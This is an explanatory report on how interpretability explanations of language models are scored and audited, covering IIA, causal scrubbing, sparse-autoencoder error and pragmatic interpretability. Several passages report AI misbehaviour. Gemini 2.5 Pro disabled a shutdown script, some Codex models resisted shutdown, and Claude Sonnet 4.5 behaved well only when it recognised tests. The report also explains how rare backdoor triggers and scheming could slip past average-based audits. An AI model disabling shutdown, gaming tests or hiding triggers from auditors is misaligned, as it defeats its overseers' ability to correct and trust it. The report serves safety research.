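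Real features can fail in this way too. Lee and colleagues cite an SAE feature for refusing requests that researchers had identified from a model's activations on chat-formatted text. It failed to generalise when the same model processed ordinary web text. In this case, a program can check whether text is in chat format. But a search for the inputs on which an explanation works produces a list of examples, which may not reveal a rule for classifying new inputs.

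Testing only within the stated domain can also make an explanation look better than it is. Redwood Research describes models that use a shortcut where it works and have other circuits that suppress it where it doesn't. On data where the shortcut works, the suppressing circuits only interfere with it, so an explanation that leaves them out can score higher than it should. That explanation is then missing the circuits that suppress the shortcut on other data.

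Developers may be unable to test a scheming model on the input that matters most, which is a real opportunity to take control. The model may behave just as the explanation predicts until it gets one.

Geiger and colleagues accept that safety may require perfect faithfulness on some domains, but someone still has to identify those domains. Within this school, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), who include Icard and Potts, come closest to a practical answer in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They use the explanation itself to check new inputs. One method tests whether the network has computed the variables it needs according to the explanation. The other reads the values of those variables to predict whether the output will be correct.

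The test tasks included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. Both methods were good at separating correct outputs from incorrect ones on familiar kinds of input. On unfamiliar kinds, they did better than methods based on internal features chosen without regard to their causal role. This is evidence that an explanation found on one set of inputs can help flag errors on another. However, the measure used, AUC-ROC, describes how well a method ranks correct outputs above incorrect ones, so a method can score well and still miss some failures. The measure also requires a task with a correct answer, whereas many safety questions are about what a model is trying to do.

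A check that the expected mechanism is present can miss other mechanisms. Suppose the threshold network had one more unit, which reversed the answer whenever a third number was 7,431. On that input, A and B would still hold the values the explanation predicts, so a check on them would pass. In this small example, someone could catch the error by comparing the network's answer with the simple model's. But an explanation of how a language model does one task doesn't predict everything the model writes, so there is often no complete answer to compare.

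Developers can sometimes enforce an explanation's domain by restricting the model's inputs. For example, if a network checks parentheses, a program can reject every other kind of input before it reaches the network. But a general-purpose assistant has to accept almost any text, including kinds of request that nobody thought of when testing the explanation.

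## The case for judging explanations by what an audit finds

A developer who can't explain 99% of an assistant or restrict it to tested inputs still has to decide whether interpretability is useful. Nanda proposes testing whether interpretability tools outperform simpler methods on a given task, an approach his team calls pragmatic interpretability. In December 2025, Google DeepMind proposed judging even attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks by their results on tasks rather than by how closely an explanation reproduces the network.

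The team calls these jobs proxy tasks, because the real aim usually concerns future models that nobody can study yet. A task is a good proxy if succeeding at it would change researchers' minds about whether they are closer to the real aim. One example is to give a model a secret goal and ask other researchers to find it. Another is to predict which change to a prompt will stop a bad behaviour.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, thought in 2023 that most of the field already saw its work this way. Commenting under *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, he guessed, without having surveyed his colleagues, that few of them rested their hopes on explaining nearly all of a model's performance, although some said they did when asked. The sceptics in that post also wanted more projects that put interpretability to use and compared it with other methods.

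### What reconstruction scores left out

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). At first it judged them by their reconstruction error and by how few features they used. The scores improved, but the researchers couldn't tell how a smaller error affected what SAEs could do.

Researchers learned more when they tried to use sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They had predicted that a classifier built from a few SAE features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. SAEs also worked poorly for making models forget things. But they were good at revealing things nobody was looking for. In a project on why models make up facts, researchers found features that seemed to track whether the model had information about a person or thing. By changing the strength of these features, they could make the model invent answers where it would otherwise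 have declined, or decline questions it could easily answer.

In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that SAEs are useful for suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but that much simpler methods work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. No single reconstruction score could have predicted both results, which is a good reason not to choose tools by that score alone. However, none of these tasks involved showing that a model had nothing dangerous in it.

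### Two problems in real models

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Anthropic's researchers recorded the model's internal state on two prompts, one describing a test and one describing a real user, and subtracted one state from the other to get a steering vector. When they used this vector to push the model's state away from "this is a test", the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They understood very little else about what the model was doing, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than the steering vector.

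The case is a success for working with a model's internals, but it explains very little, and Google DeepMind classes it as control rather than understanding. Another possible explanation for the 8% is that the vector contains something related to misalignment, in which case the researchers would have caused some of the bad behaviour they thought they were uncovering. The team doubts this happened but considers it important to check. Checking requires finding out what the vector represents inside the network, which raises the question of faithfulness again, though only for one direction in activation space.

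In the other case, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems on a computer. Under its instructions, it would be shut down if it requested the next problem before finishing them all. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and concluded that it was confused about whether the maths or the shutdown took priority. When they changed the prompt to state that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model complied every time.

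The explanation covers a tiny part of what Gemini does, but it led to a prediction that could easily have failed. The explanation doesn't apply to every model, since the research group Palisade later found that some Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

Researchers solved the Gemini case without looking inside the network. This fits an objection in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that anything people want to do with interpretability is probably better done without it. Nanda's team partly agrees. It advises researchers to start with prompting and reading the chain of thought, and to try more complicated tools only when these fail. A method that repeatedly does worse than simpler ones should get less attention, as happened with the team's own work on SAEs.

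### Why Nanda settles for several imperfect checks

Many people argue that interpretability is essential because a deceptive model can tell its developers what they want to hear, but would find it much harder to fake its internal computation. Nanda used to believe this, but in his 2025 essay on deceptive AI he objected that people who make this argument hold behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either.

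Interpretability tools miss things, and researchers misread some of what they find. Researchers also have no ground truth for what a network computes, so every measure of progress is a proxy. Nanda thinks models have some clean structure along with a long tail of special cases and partly learned patterns. He guesses that deception would be in the clean part but can't be sure. A capable enough model might learn to arrange its computation so that the tools give misleading results.

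He is less sure how far the field could get if AI systems did the research, perhaps by inspecting every feature in an SAE. He doesn't expect current research to produce anything highly reliable, so he would rather combine several methods.

A weak check adds to a stronger one only if it catches cases the stronger one misses. Suppose, as an invented example, that reading the chain of thought catches 70% of dangerous plans and an SAE catches 40%. If their failures are independent, the two together miss 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%, and catch 82%. If the SAE catches only plans that reading the chain of thought also catches, the total stays at 70%. It is hard to show that the tools fail in different cases when a model is trying to hide its plans from both.

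Some critics think this gives up too early. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post called it part of a "marginalist" turn, in which researchers look for modest reductions in risk and stop seeking the deep understanding that might solve misalignment. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving a metric. Someone replied under the DeepMind post that many people believe incremental work can reduce the risk substantially, and that most progress comes this way. The DeepMind team still wants some researchers to pursue full reverse-engineering as one bet among several.

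### Uses that don't need a near-complete explanation

Greenblatt listed some hopes for interpretability that falls short of 99%, along with his concerns about them. Marks found this the most useful part of the dialogue and added another hope.

Suppose a model has one feature for "this is true" and another for "people believe this". The two nearly always agree on statements that people can label, so a probe trained on those labels could track either. Marks suggested finding all the features that classify the labelled statements well and trusting a new statement only if they all mark it as true. Researchers could also look at what feeds into each feature. A feature that depends on features for social reasoning is more likely to track what people believe.

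Marks pointed to earlier work on an image classifier, in which researchers roughly identified what its attention heads responded to, such as colour or texture. They disabled the heads most likely to follow misleading cues, and the classifier then generalised as they wanted without better labels.

Greenblatt thought the idea was reasonable but saw several ways it could fail. Researchers might find 30,000 features that all look somewhat like truth, with no clear point to stop counting. The connections between features might be too diffuse to make sense of, or the model might have no prominent feature for truth. He guessed that the image classifier's task was easy enough to do without a large part of the network.

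Much of their disagreement was about precision. Marks only needed to tell truth from popular belief, which he considered a big difference. Greenblatt replied that if that little precision was enough, an ordinary probe should work too, and that beating the probe would take more precision. He suggested a hybrid in which researchers train several different probes for truth, then study how they connect to the rest of the network. Marks hadn't thought of this and said it would be very exciting if it worked.

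In a companion to its December post, Google DeepMind describes further uses that don't depend on high-confidence explanations. These are some of them, with a difficulty for each:

| Use | What a partial explanation could contribute | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating an incident | Evidence on whether a model that put a security hole in some code was scheming or confused | A model that schemes rarely and carefully may leave no clear evidence |
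| Testing a model that recognises tests | A way to suppress the recognition | The change may affect other behaviour |
| Monitoring a model in use | A cheap probe that decides when to run a slower, more expensive check | Probes may fail on new models or unfamiliar inputs |
| Influencing what a model learns | A way to block an unwanted concept during training | Enough training pressure gets around the block, and better data may work as well |

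The team describes its aim in investigating incidents as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". Investigators need enough evidence about one action and don't have to show that the rest of the model is harmless. This standard is easier to meet, but an investigation can also clear a model, as the Gemini one did. If investigators wrongly attributed sabotage to confusion, the developer might fix a prompt and keep using a scheming model. The explanation of that one action would therefore have to be quite reliable, even if it covered nothing else.

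### Amodei's target

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants interpretability to do much more than help with single incidents. He wrote that the company's goal is to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. A developer would use something like a brain scan to check a model for flaws such as tendencies to lie or seek power, then train the model to correct them and scan it again.

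Amodei said he would bet strongly on such a scan within five to ten years, but he feared that very powerful AI would arrive first. The tools he described were still far from that goal. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, which would mean the company had found about 3% at most.

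Amodei and Nanda disagree less than they seem to. Both care about what the tools detect, and neither requires them to explain a particular share of a model's performance. Amodei writes that every advance helps and that interpretability is one safeguard among others. Nanda edited his essay after realising that he had been arguing against a stronger claim than Amodei's. Their standards of reliability also differ. Nanda was writing about superintelligent systems and suggested, loosely, that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. A scan that found 80% of a model's problems would find "most" of them but fall far short of that standard.

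Amodei and Nanda disagree about how much to trust a clean scan. Amodei expects these scans to become a key part of how developers test and deploy their most capable models, which makes sense only if the scans rarely miss anything serious. Nanda thinks failing to find misalignment is weak evidence that a model is aligned. He did not become more hopeful during 2025. In Wiblin's account of their July interview, Nanda saw no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking. In a companion post in December, his team called interpretability weak at being "complete or precise".

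Amodei and Nanda's team also differ on using interpretability in training. Amodei compares interpretability to a set of exam questions that the model must not see in advance. If developers train a model directly on what the tools show, it may learn to look good on them, so he wants developers to be very hesitant to do this with production models. Even looking at the results too often while adjusting the training would gradually leak information. Nanda's team is keener to use a model's internals during training, though it accepts that such methods stop working under enough optimization pressure. For an audit to count as evidence, auditors need to know whether anyone used the same tools to train the model.

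### Problems that nobody planted

To claim that a tool detects most of a model's problems, researchers have to know how many problems the model has. Nobody knows this for a real model, so researchers plant problems and test whether auditors can find them. A tool may work well on planted problems and still miss one that arises on its own.

One of Google DeepMind's favourite examples is an auditing exercise in which Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and blinded teams tried to discover it. The auditors had a dataset that included some of the documents used to plant the objective. These were obviously suspicious, so some of the successful methods amounted to a sophisticated search for odd documents. Google DeepMind found it "highly unclear" whether this would work on a model with a real hidden objective, though it still thought the exercise had taught people something about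 finding hidden goals.

It also warns against tuning tools to a proxy task. A lie detector that responds only to thoughts like "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark of such thoughts but miss a model that deceives more subtly. Greenblatt's doubts about testing tools on models built to scheme also apply here.

Planted problems could also make interpretability look less useful than it is. A research model with a hidden objective may reveal it under clever questioning because nobody has trained the model much on what to say. Companies train commercial assistants far more heavily on this, so questioning might work less well on them, even though the evidence inside them remained.

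One way to answer the objection is to study problems that nobody planted, as in the Sonnet and Gemini cases. Nanda's team has also used language models to search the training transcripts of Gemini 3 Pro and found signs that the model recognised tests, along with outbursts such as "My trust in reality is fading". These examples are more realistic, but nobody knows the full set of problems. Auditors who find ten can't tell whether they missed one or a thousand, so they can't calculate the detection rate that Amodei's target needs.

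A discovery doesn't depend on that rate, because auditors can confirm it by testing the model's behaviour. When a tool finds nothing, auditors have to rely mostly on its track record, which is based largely on problems that researchers planted.

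## What an average faithfulness score leaves open

A clean audit would be more convincing if the auditors also had an explanation of the model that they knew to be accurate. The usual evidence of accuracy is a score such as interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) or the percentage of loss recovered. Both are based on averages over many tests, so they can be excellent even if the explanation is completely wrong about a few inputs, and a dangerous mechanism may need only a few inputs to cause harm.

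### Worst-case and average error

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) formally defines both kinds of error. The paper is about scientific models in general, and its running example is a simplified account of how winds over the Pacific affect sea temperature, but the definitions work equally well for a network and an explanation of it.

Let u be an input, i an intervention on the network, and u′ the matching input for the simple model. As before, τ translates the network's state and ω translates the intervention. The worst-case error is

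max over i and u of dist( τ(network's state on u after i), simple model's state on u′ after ω(i) )

where dist measures how far apart two states of the simple model are. The simple model is an approximate abstraction with error α if this maximum is no greater than α. When α is 0, the abstraction is exact.

Another of their definitions gives each input a probability, Pr(u), and averages over inputs:

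max over i of Σ Pr(u) × dist( … )

This still uses the worst intervention. A looser version also averages over the network interventions that count as the same intervention on the simple model. Another measure ignores small errors and gives only the probability that the error reaches some level β.

The average error, the worst-case error and the probability of a large error can give very different results. In the addition example from Geiger and colleagues, the average error is 4.5, although no input has that error. The worst-case error is 10, and the probability of an error of at least 10 is 45%.

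Averaging is well justified in ordinary science. Beckers and colleagues point out that people often use an abstraction to exclude rare cases. Someone who sets a room to 70°F doesn't expect the heater to superheat one corner and freeze the rest so that the average is 70°F. A model of room temperature can ignore that case because nobody is trying to bring it about. But some users of a language model deliberately look for strange inputs, and a scheming model might wait for an unusual situation before acting.

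Even a worst-case error depends on what dist measures. Beckers and colleagues let the researcher choose dist and give no weight to variables that don't matter for the purpose. If dist compares only the answers to maths problems, an explanation can have a worst-case error of 0 and still be wrong about everything else the model does.

Small errors in describing a network's state can also become large errors in an explanation. Suppose an SAE reconstructs a network's internal state without ever changing the network's overall state by more than α, and an explanation is an exact abstraction of the network with this reconstruction in place. By a result of Beckers and colleagues, the explanation's error on the original network is at most kα, where k is the most that τ magnifies the difference between the two networks' states. If τ turns values above 0.5 into True and all others into False, a reconstruction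 that changes 0.51 to 0.49 also changes True to False. If we count that as a difference of 1, τ has magnified a difference of 0.02 fifty times.

Geiger and colleagues give a more general formula that covers both worst-case and average error:

S over i drawn from P of Sim( τ(network's state after i), simple model's state after ω(i) )

Sim compares the two states, P gives the probability of each intervention and input, and S combines the results. If Sim is a distance and S is the maximum, the result is the worst-case error over the interventions that P can produce. If Sim is 1 when the outputs match and 0 when they don't, and S is the mean, the result is IIA. A researcher who reports IIA has therefore chosen to count failures in proportion to how often they occur.

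*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) calls an explanation η-faithful if its output differs from the circuit's by at most η across the inputs of a task. Taken literally, this limits the error on every input, so a single larger error disqualifies the explanation. But the paper's formal definition doesn't specify how to combine the differences on separate inputs. It limits the error on every input only if it uses the largest difference, because with an average, a few inputs can have errors much larger than η.

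### What an average error rules out

Suppose the error on each input lies between 0 and 1, and the average is e. If a share p of the inputs have errors above some level t, those inputs contribute at least p × t to the average, so p can be at most e/t. With an average error of 0.01, at most 2% of inputs can have an error above 0.5.

An average error of 0.01 limits how many inputs can have large errors, but not which ones. Any input that makes up less than 1% of the distribution can have an error of 1, the largest possible, without raising the average above 0.01. An explanation with that average might be off by 0.01 on every input, which would hardly matter, or it might be perfect on 99% of inputs and completely wrong on the rest.

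A rare failure has little effect on the usual scores. In an invented example, a model behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger phrase, which occurs in 1 of every 100,000 inputs. An explanation describes the model perfectly except that it omits the trigger. Each interchange intervention uses two inputs, so about 2 in 100,000 involve a trigger. If the explanation gets all of those wrong, its IIA is about 99.998%.

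For the percentage of loss recovered, suppose the original loss is 2, the shuffled loss is 10, and the omission adds 10 units of loss on each trigger input. If one test input in 100,000 contains the trigger, the omission raises the average loss by 0.0001, so the scrubbed loss is 2.0001. The score is (10 − 2.0001) / (10 − 2), or 99.99875%. If the model answers 10 million queries a day and the trigger is as common in them as in the test data, the trigger still appears about 100 times a day.

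| How often the trigger occurs | IIA | Loss recovered | Times it fires in 10 million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.8% | 99.875% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.998% | 99.99875% | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.99998% | 99.9999875% | 1 |

All of these scores meet Greenblatt's 99% threshold, and all but those in the top row meet the 99.9% that Nanda suggested for enumerative safety. A developer could require a higher score, but the score needed to rule out a trigger depends on how rare the trigger is, which nobody knows beforehand. Its frequency can also change, because anyone who discovers the phrase can put it in every query. The old average would then no longer apply to the inputs the model receives.

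Real explanations are much less complete than this one. Redwood Research's more specific account of induction heads left 14% of the gap unexplained, and nobody would notice if that included the 0.00125% that the trigger accounts for here. The worst-case error would reveal the omission, but computing it would require running the language model on every possible input, which nobody can do. A random sample of a few thousand swaps would probably contain no trigger.

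### Perfect scores on untrained networks

A score of 100% can also be meaningless if researchers may use any alignment they like. Our earlier tests of the maximum network paired A′, "the first number exceeds 3", with the single unit U. Researchers often use a more flexible method, in which they convert a layer's whole state into new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates, and convert the result back into a network state. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, call this conversion an alignment map and ask what happens if it can be arbitrarily complex.

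The maximum network shows the problem. When each number can only be 2 or 8, its three units have four possible states, and an alignment map can simply give each one a label:

| Input | U, V and W | A′ and B′ |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 0, 0, 4 | False, False |
| (8, 2) | 6, 0, 10 | True, False |
| (2, 8) | 0, 6, 10 | False, True |
| (8, 8) | 0, 0, 16 | True, True |

To set A′ to True on the input (2, 2), we look up the state labelled "True, False" and load 6, 0 and 10 into the units. Half their total is 8, so the network answers True, as the explanation predicts. This works in all sixteen cases, so the IIA of the wrong explanation rises from 81% to 100%. But the network still doesn't compare each number with 3, because those comparisons are built into the table instead.

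Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable alignment map exists for any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different states in every layer.
- For every possible output, each layer has at least one state that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
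- The network solves the task.

Because different inputs produce different states, a sufficiently complex map can recover the original input from the state alone. It can also produce a state that makes the network give whatever answer the algorithm predicts, since every output is reachable. With such a map, the algorithm can pass every interchange intervention even if the network computes its answers in some other way.

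Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable, though they acknowledge some networks violate them. They note that the theorem doesn't show that anyone could find such a map from limited data. To test this, they trained maps of different complexity and measured IIA on held-out examples.

In one experiment, the task was a version of deciding whether two pairs are alike. The most complex map reached an IIA above 80% on a small network with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task. The other main experiment used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The algorithm tested there has one internal variable, which records the order in which the names appear.

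They applied it to language models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two largest models learned the task in training, yet the non-linear map reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size. The untrained models don't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The map itself had probably learned to produce the right answers.

No kind of map worked for an algorithm that simply copies the first object into an internal variable. IIA stayed around 50% with all of them. Further experiments suggested that even the non-linear map was too small for this algorithm.

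### Restricting the alignment map

The natural reply is to limit the maps that researchers may use. Sutter and colleagues agree that the problem in their theorem doesn't arise if the maps have to be linear. The linear maps in their experiments were rotations, or rotations combined with reflections, which can change the axes used to describe the state but can't act as a lookup table. On the largest Pythia model, IIA with the linear map roughly followed the model's performance during training and came close to 100% only once the model was fully trained. In the maximum network, no map of this kind makes the wrong explanation correct in all sixteen cases.

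Sun and Toneva similarly conclude from their own theorem that researchers have to restrict the alignments they accept. The theorem applies to two circuits that give the same outputs, each with at least one part that doesn't affect the output. If any translation is allowed, each circuit translates exactly into the other, however differently they work.

It is hard to justify any particular restriction. A linear map assumes that the network represents concepts as directions in its internal state, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks represent some concepts in other ways. If a dangerous mechanism relied on one of these other representations, a linear test could miss it. A more flexible map might find the mechanism, but it might also find one that doesn't exist. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between these risks. Linear maps don't completely avoid the second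 risk either, since their IIA was sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy on the task.

Tests on new inputs can help. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map failed to generalise and IIA was low. Repeating the search on a copy of the network with random weights would also reveal whether the map performs the computation itself instead of finding it in the network. Both checks make a high IIA more informative, but IIA is still an average, so a rare trigger would still have little effect on it.

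### How causal scrubbing can accept an incomplete hypothesis

Causal scrubbing doesn't train an alignment map, but it can also give a good score to an explanation that misses something important. Redwood Research describes two ways this can happen.

One case involves circuits that suppress a shortcut. Suppose one circuit in a network copies names from earlier in a text, and another suppresses the copying when the evidence for it is weak. Researchers test the network on text where copying is always right. On 90% of the inputs, the evidence is strong and the network answers correctly. On the other 10%, the suppressing circuit is active and the network answers incorrectly, so its accuracy is 90%.

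A hypothesis that mentions only the copying implies that the suppressing circuit is unimportant, so scrubbing gives that circuit a value from a random input. The circuit is still active 10% of the time, but mostly on inputs where the evidence is strong enough to overcome it. The network now goes wrong only when weak evidence coincides by chance with an active suppressing circuit, which happens 1% of the time (10% of 10%). Accuracy rises to 99%, so the hypothesis seems to explain more than all of the network's success even though it leaves out a real mechanism.

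The other involves errors that occur together. Suppose a network estimates a quantity by adding two terms. Each term is half the correct value plus an error of +1 or −1, and both terms have the same error on each input. The network is always off by 2, so its average squared error is 4. If a hypothesis ignores the shared error, scrubbing can take the two terms from different inputs with the same correct value. The errors then cancel half the time, and the average squared error falls to 2. If a false claim elsewhere in the hypothesis raised the average squared error by 2, it would return to 4 and the hypothesis would score exactly 100%.

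An opponent of the kind Redwood Research proposes could expose both omissions. For example, the opponent could add the claim that the suppressing circuit depends on how strong the evidence is. Scrubbing would then have to take that circuit's value from an input with equally strong evidence, and accuracy would return from 99% to 90%. Adding the claim that the two terms share an error would raise the average squared error from 2 back to 4.

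This check depends on the opponent finding the missing mechanism, which may be as hard as explaining the network. An opponent looking for the biggest change in the average would also have little reason to mention the rare trigger, since it adds only 0.0001 to the loss. The opponent would have much more reason to mention it if the goal were to find the biggest change on any single input.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

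By 2024, researchers had published many circuits but had no agreed way to decide whether one was good enough. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests of how well a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, how far that behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts. Of the six published circuits they tested, those that researchers had built into a model matched the ideal, while those discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees.

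These tests improved on judging by eye whether a score was high enough. But a statistical test on sampled prompts only supports a claim about the population the prompts came from, so a circuit could pass and still fail on a prompt that almost never occurs.

A good circuit may also not be the only one. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues showed that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits. Sun and Toneva responded by asking the narrower question of whether two models share an explanation, whatever it is. They make variants of each model by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task, then compare the variants' internal states. If the models share an explanation, a variant of one should be about as similar to the other model as to its own original. Their score for this, called congruity, runs from 0 to 1.

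One test of congruity used 600 small transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The transformers used six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. Congruity averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the two groups. On the name-completion task, it averaged 0.13 between Pythia and GPT-2 models and 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

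The method could let researchers study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one. However, the comparison of the language models used only 200 sentences. Two models that differed only in their response to a rare trigger could look the same on all 200.

### Which tests are strictest

Full, exact causal abstraction is the strictest of these tests. Locally consistent abstraction is weaker. It checks each step of the simple model separately, without intervening on the network. We translate the network's states before and after the step into states of the simple model, then check that the simple model's rule takes the first to the second.

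Every full abstraction passes this local check, because a full abstraction must also hold when nobody intervenes. But an explanation can pass the check without being a full abstraction. Suppose the threshold network has an extra unit that computes the answer directly from the input, and the output unit D reads only that unit. On ordinary inputs, A and B still hold the right values, and D still gives True when either is near 1. The explanation therefore passes the local check even though A and B have no effect on D.

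Overwriting A would reveal this, because D wouldn't change. Causal scrubbing would too. The extra unit isn't part of the explanation, so scrubbing would give it a value from a random input, and the network's answers would no longer depend on the right numbers.

Causal scrubbing is weaker than the local check in another respect, because it uses the simple model only to group inputs. Suppose we reverse the simple model's last rule, so that it answers False when A′ or B′ is True. It is now wrong about every input, but the groups of interchangeable inputs stay the same, and so does its causal scrubbing score. The local check would reject it. So neither test is always stricter.

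| Test | What it compares | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Full abstraction | Every variable, for every input and intervention considered | Anything outside those inputs and interventions |
| Locally consistent abstraction | Each step during ordinary runs | A part that holds the right value but has no effect |
| IIA | The output after sampled swaps | A rare failure, or a wrong value inside the simple model |
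| Causal scrubbing | Average performance after permitted swaps | A wrong rule in the simple model, or errors that cancel out |

The comparison assumes that researchers have settled on an alignment map, which pairs the explanation's variables with parts of the network. If they can choose any map after seeing the network, even a wrong explanation can match the network on every interchange intervention, under the assumptions of Sutter and colleagues.

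## Whether the unexplained part is noise or mechanism

Two explanations with the same faithfulness score can leave out different things. One might miss only small inaccuracies that barely affect the network's output, in which case explaining 90% of its behaviour would be nearly as good as explaining all of it. The other might miss organised computation, which could include a hidden objective.

The input fully determines the network's internal state, so nothing in the unexplained remainder is strictly random. The remainder counts as noise if the network makes no organised use of it. In that case, replacing it with the remainder from another input would do no more harm than any other realistic disturbance of the same size.

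### The error term in causal scrubbing

Redwood Research rewrites a network as a sum of parts that people can understand, plus an error term. The hypothesis is that the understandable parts account for the network's performance. It doesn't specify what the error term does, so causal scrubbing replaces that term with its value on a random input.

Its example is a network with a single neuron that has to represent two independent numbers, x₁ and x₂. In a simple version, the correct answer is x₁² + x₂², but the neuron can only add the numbers and square the total:

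(x₁ + x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² + 2x₁x₂

The last term is interference between the two numbers. Suppose each number is 0 nine times out of ten, and otherwise equally likely to be 3 or −3.

| Input | Correct answer | Network's answer | Error term |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| (0, −3) | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| (3, 3) | 18 | 36 | 18 |
| (3, −3) | 18 | 0 | −18 |

The network is wrong only when both numbers are nonzero, which happens on 1% of inputs, so its average squared error is 3.24. If the neuron ignored x₂, the average would be 8.1, so sharing the neuron reduces the error despite the interference.

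When scrubbing takes the value of 2x₁x₂ from a random input, the errors occur on different inputs but are just as large and common. The average stays at 3.24, so the hypothesis passes. Redwood Research takes this as reassurance that the network isn't doing anything more complicated.

It warns that the approach works only if the error is unstructured. Suppose the network had a second unit that computed 2x₁x₂ and subtracted it, so that the intact network made no errors. If a researcher scrubbed the interference but left the correction alone, the correction would no longer cancel the interference, and the average squared error would rise from 0 to 6.48. The researcher would have to add the correction to the explanation.

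Scrubbing reveals this correction because the correction matters on 1% of inputs. A mechanism that acted on 1 input in 100,000 would barely show up, because inputs that rare have little effect on the average loss, as with the trigger phrase.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

In language models, researchers have mostly studied the unexplained part as the error term of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They sometimes call this error dark matter. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an internal state as a sparse combination of features plus a term ε, which it labels "noise". Treating ε as noise is a modelling assumption that several groups have tested.

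In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used linear regression to predict the error from the internal state. Across SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 models, the regression predicted 15–72% of the variation in the error itself and 70–95% of the variation in its size. Larger SAEs also mostly had high error on the same text as smaller ones.

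An error can be predictable even if the SAE hasn't missed a mechanism. If an SAE made every state 10% too small, a regression could predict the error perfectly, but the reconstruction would be wrong only in scale. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10% too small. Engels and colleagues checked whether this shrinkage explained the predictability and found that the predicted errors pointed in a noticeably different direction from the state, so shrinkage couldn't be the whole explanation.

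New SAEs trained on the errors of an existing one failed to explain 54% of the linearly predictable part and 59% of the rest. Features from the predictable part were also slightly easier to interpret. This suggests that some of the error consists of ordinary features the first SAE hadn't learned.

In the middle layers, the part of the error that a linear regression could not predict stayed about constant as dictionaries grew, if the number of active features was held fixed. Engels and colleagues suspect that this part contains fewer missing features than the predictable part, so larger dictionaries may not remove it. A better method for choosing which features to activate cut the total error by 3–5% but left this part almost unchanged.

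Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, give the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to one layer of Gemma 2 9B. For a dictionary of d features, the unexplained share of the variance is

0.186 + 2.708 × d^(−0.317)

By this formula, a dictionary of about 16,000 features leaves 31% unexplained and one of about a million leaves 22%. The unexplained share would never fall below 18.6%, however large the dictionary. But that floor is an extrapolation beyond the sizes anyone measured, and Shi and colleagues caution that it doesn't prove other methods would hit the same limit. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* suggests only that the error "might even be irreducible".

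The usual scores can also make the remainder look far smaller than it is. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few activations are so large that one direction holds nearly all the variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, only about 0.11% of the variance lies outside that direction, so an SAE that leaves a third of that unexplained still explains 99.96% of the total. Across the models they tested, SAEs left 12–33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

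Some of the unexplained share in Qwen came from the training method. When Delisle and Tan trained the SAE with the dominant direction removed and added that direction back afterwards, the share fell from 33% to about 22%. In the other models they tried, the error outside that direction fell by less than 5%.

### Rare features and dense computation

SAEs miss some kinds of structure more often than others. Shi and colleagues describe a synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, who generated the data themselves and so knew every true feature. When some features were much more common than others, two types of SAE explained 71% of the variance but found only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. Other types found up to 43%. If the same holds for language models, a feature that matters only in a rare situation is more likely than average to be in the part the SAE doesn't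 explain.

SAEs also do badly with computation that uses many directions at once. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) considers a state that combines a simple cue, which lies along one direction, with a component spread evenly over many directions. An SAE limited to a fixed number of active features can keep the cue, but the share of the spread-out component it recovers falls towards zero as the number of directions grows.

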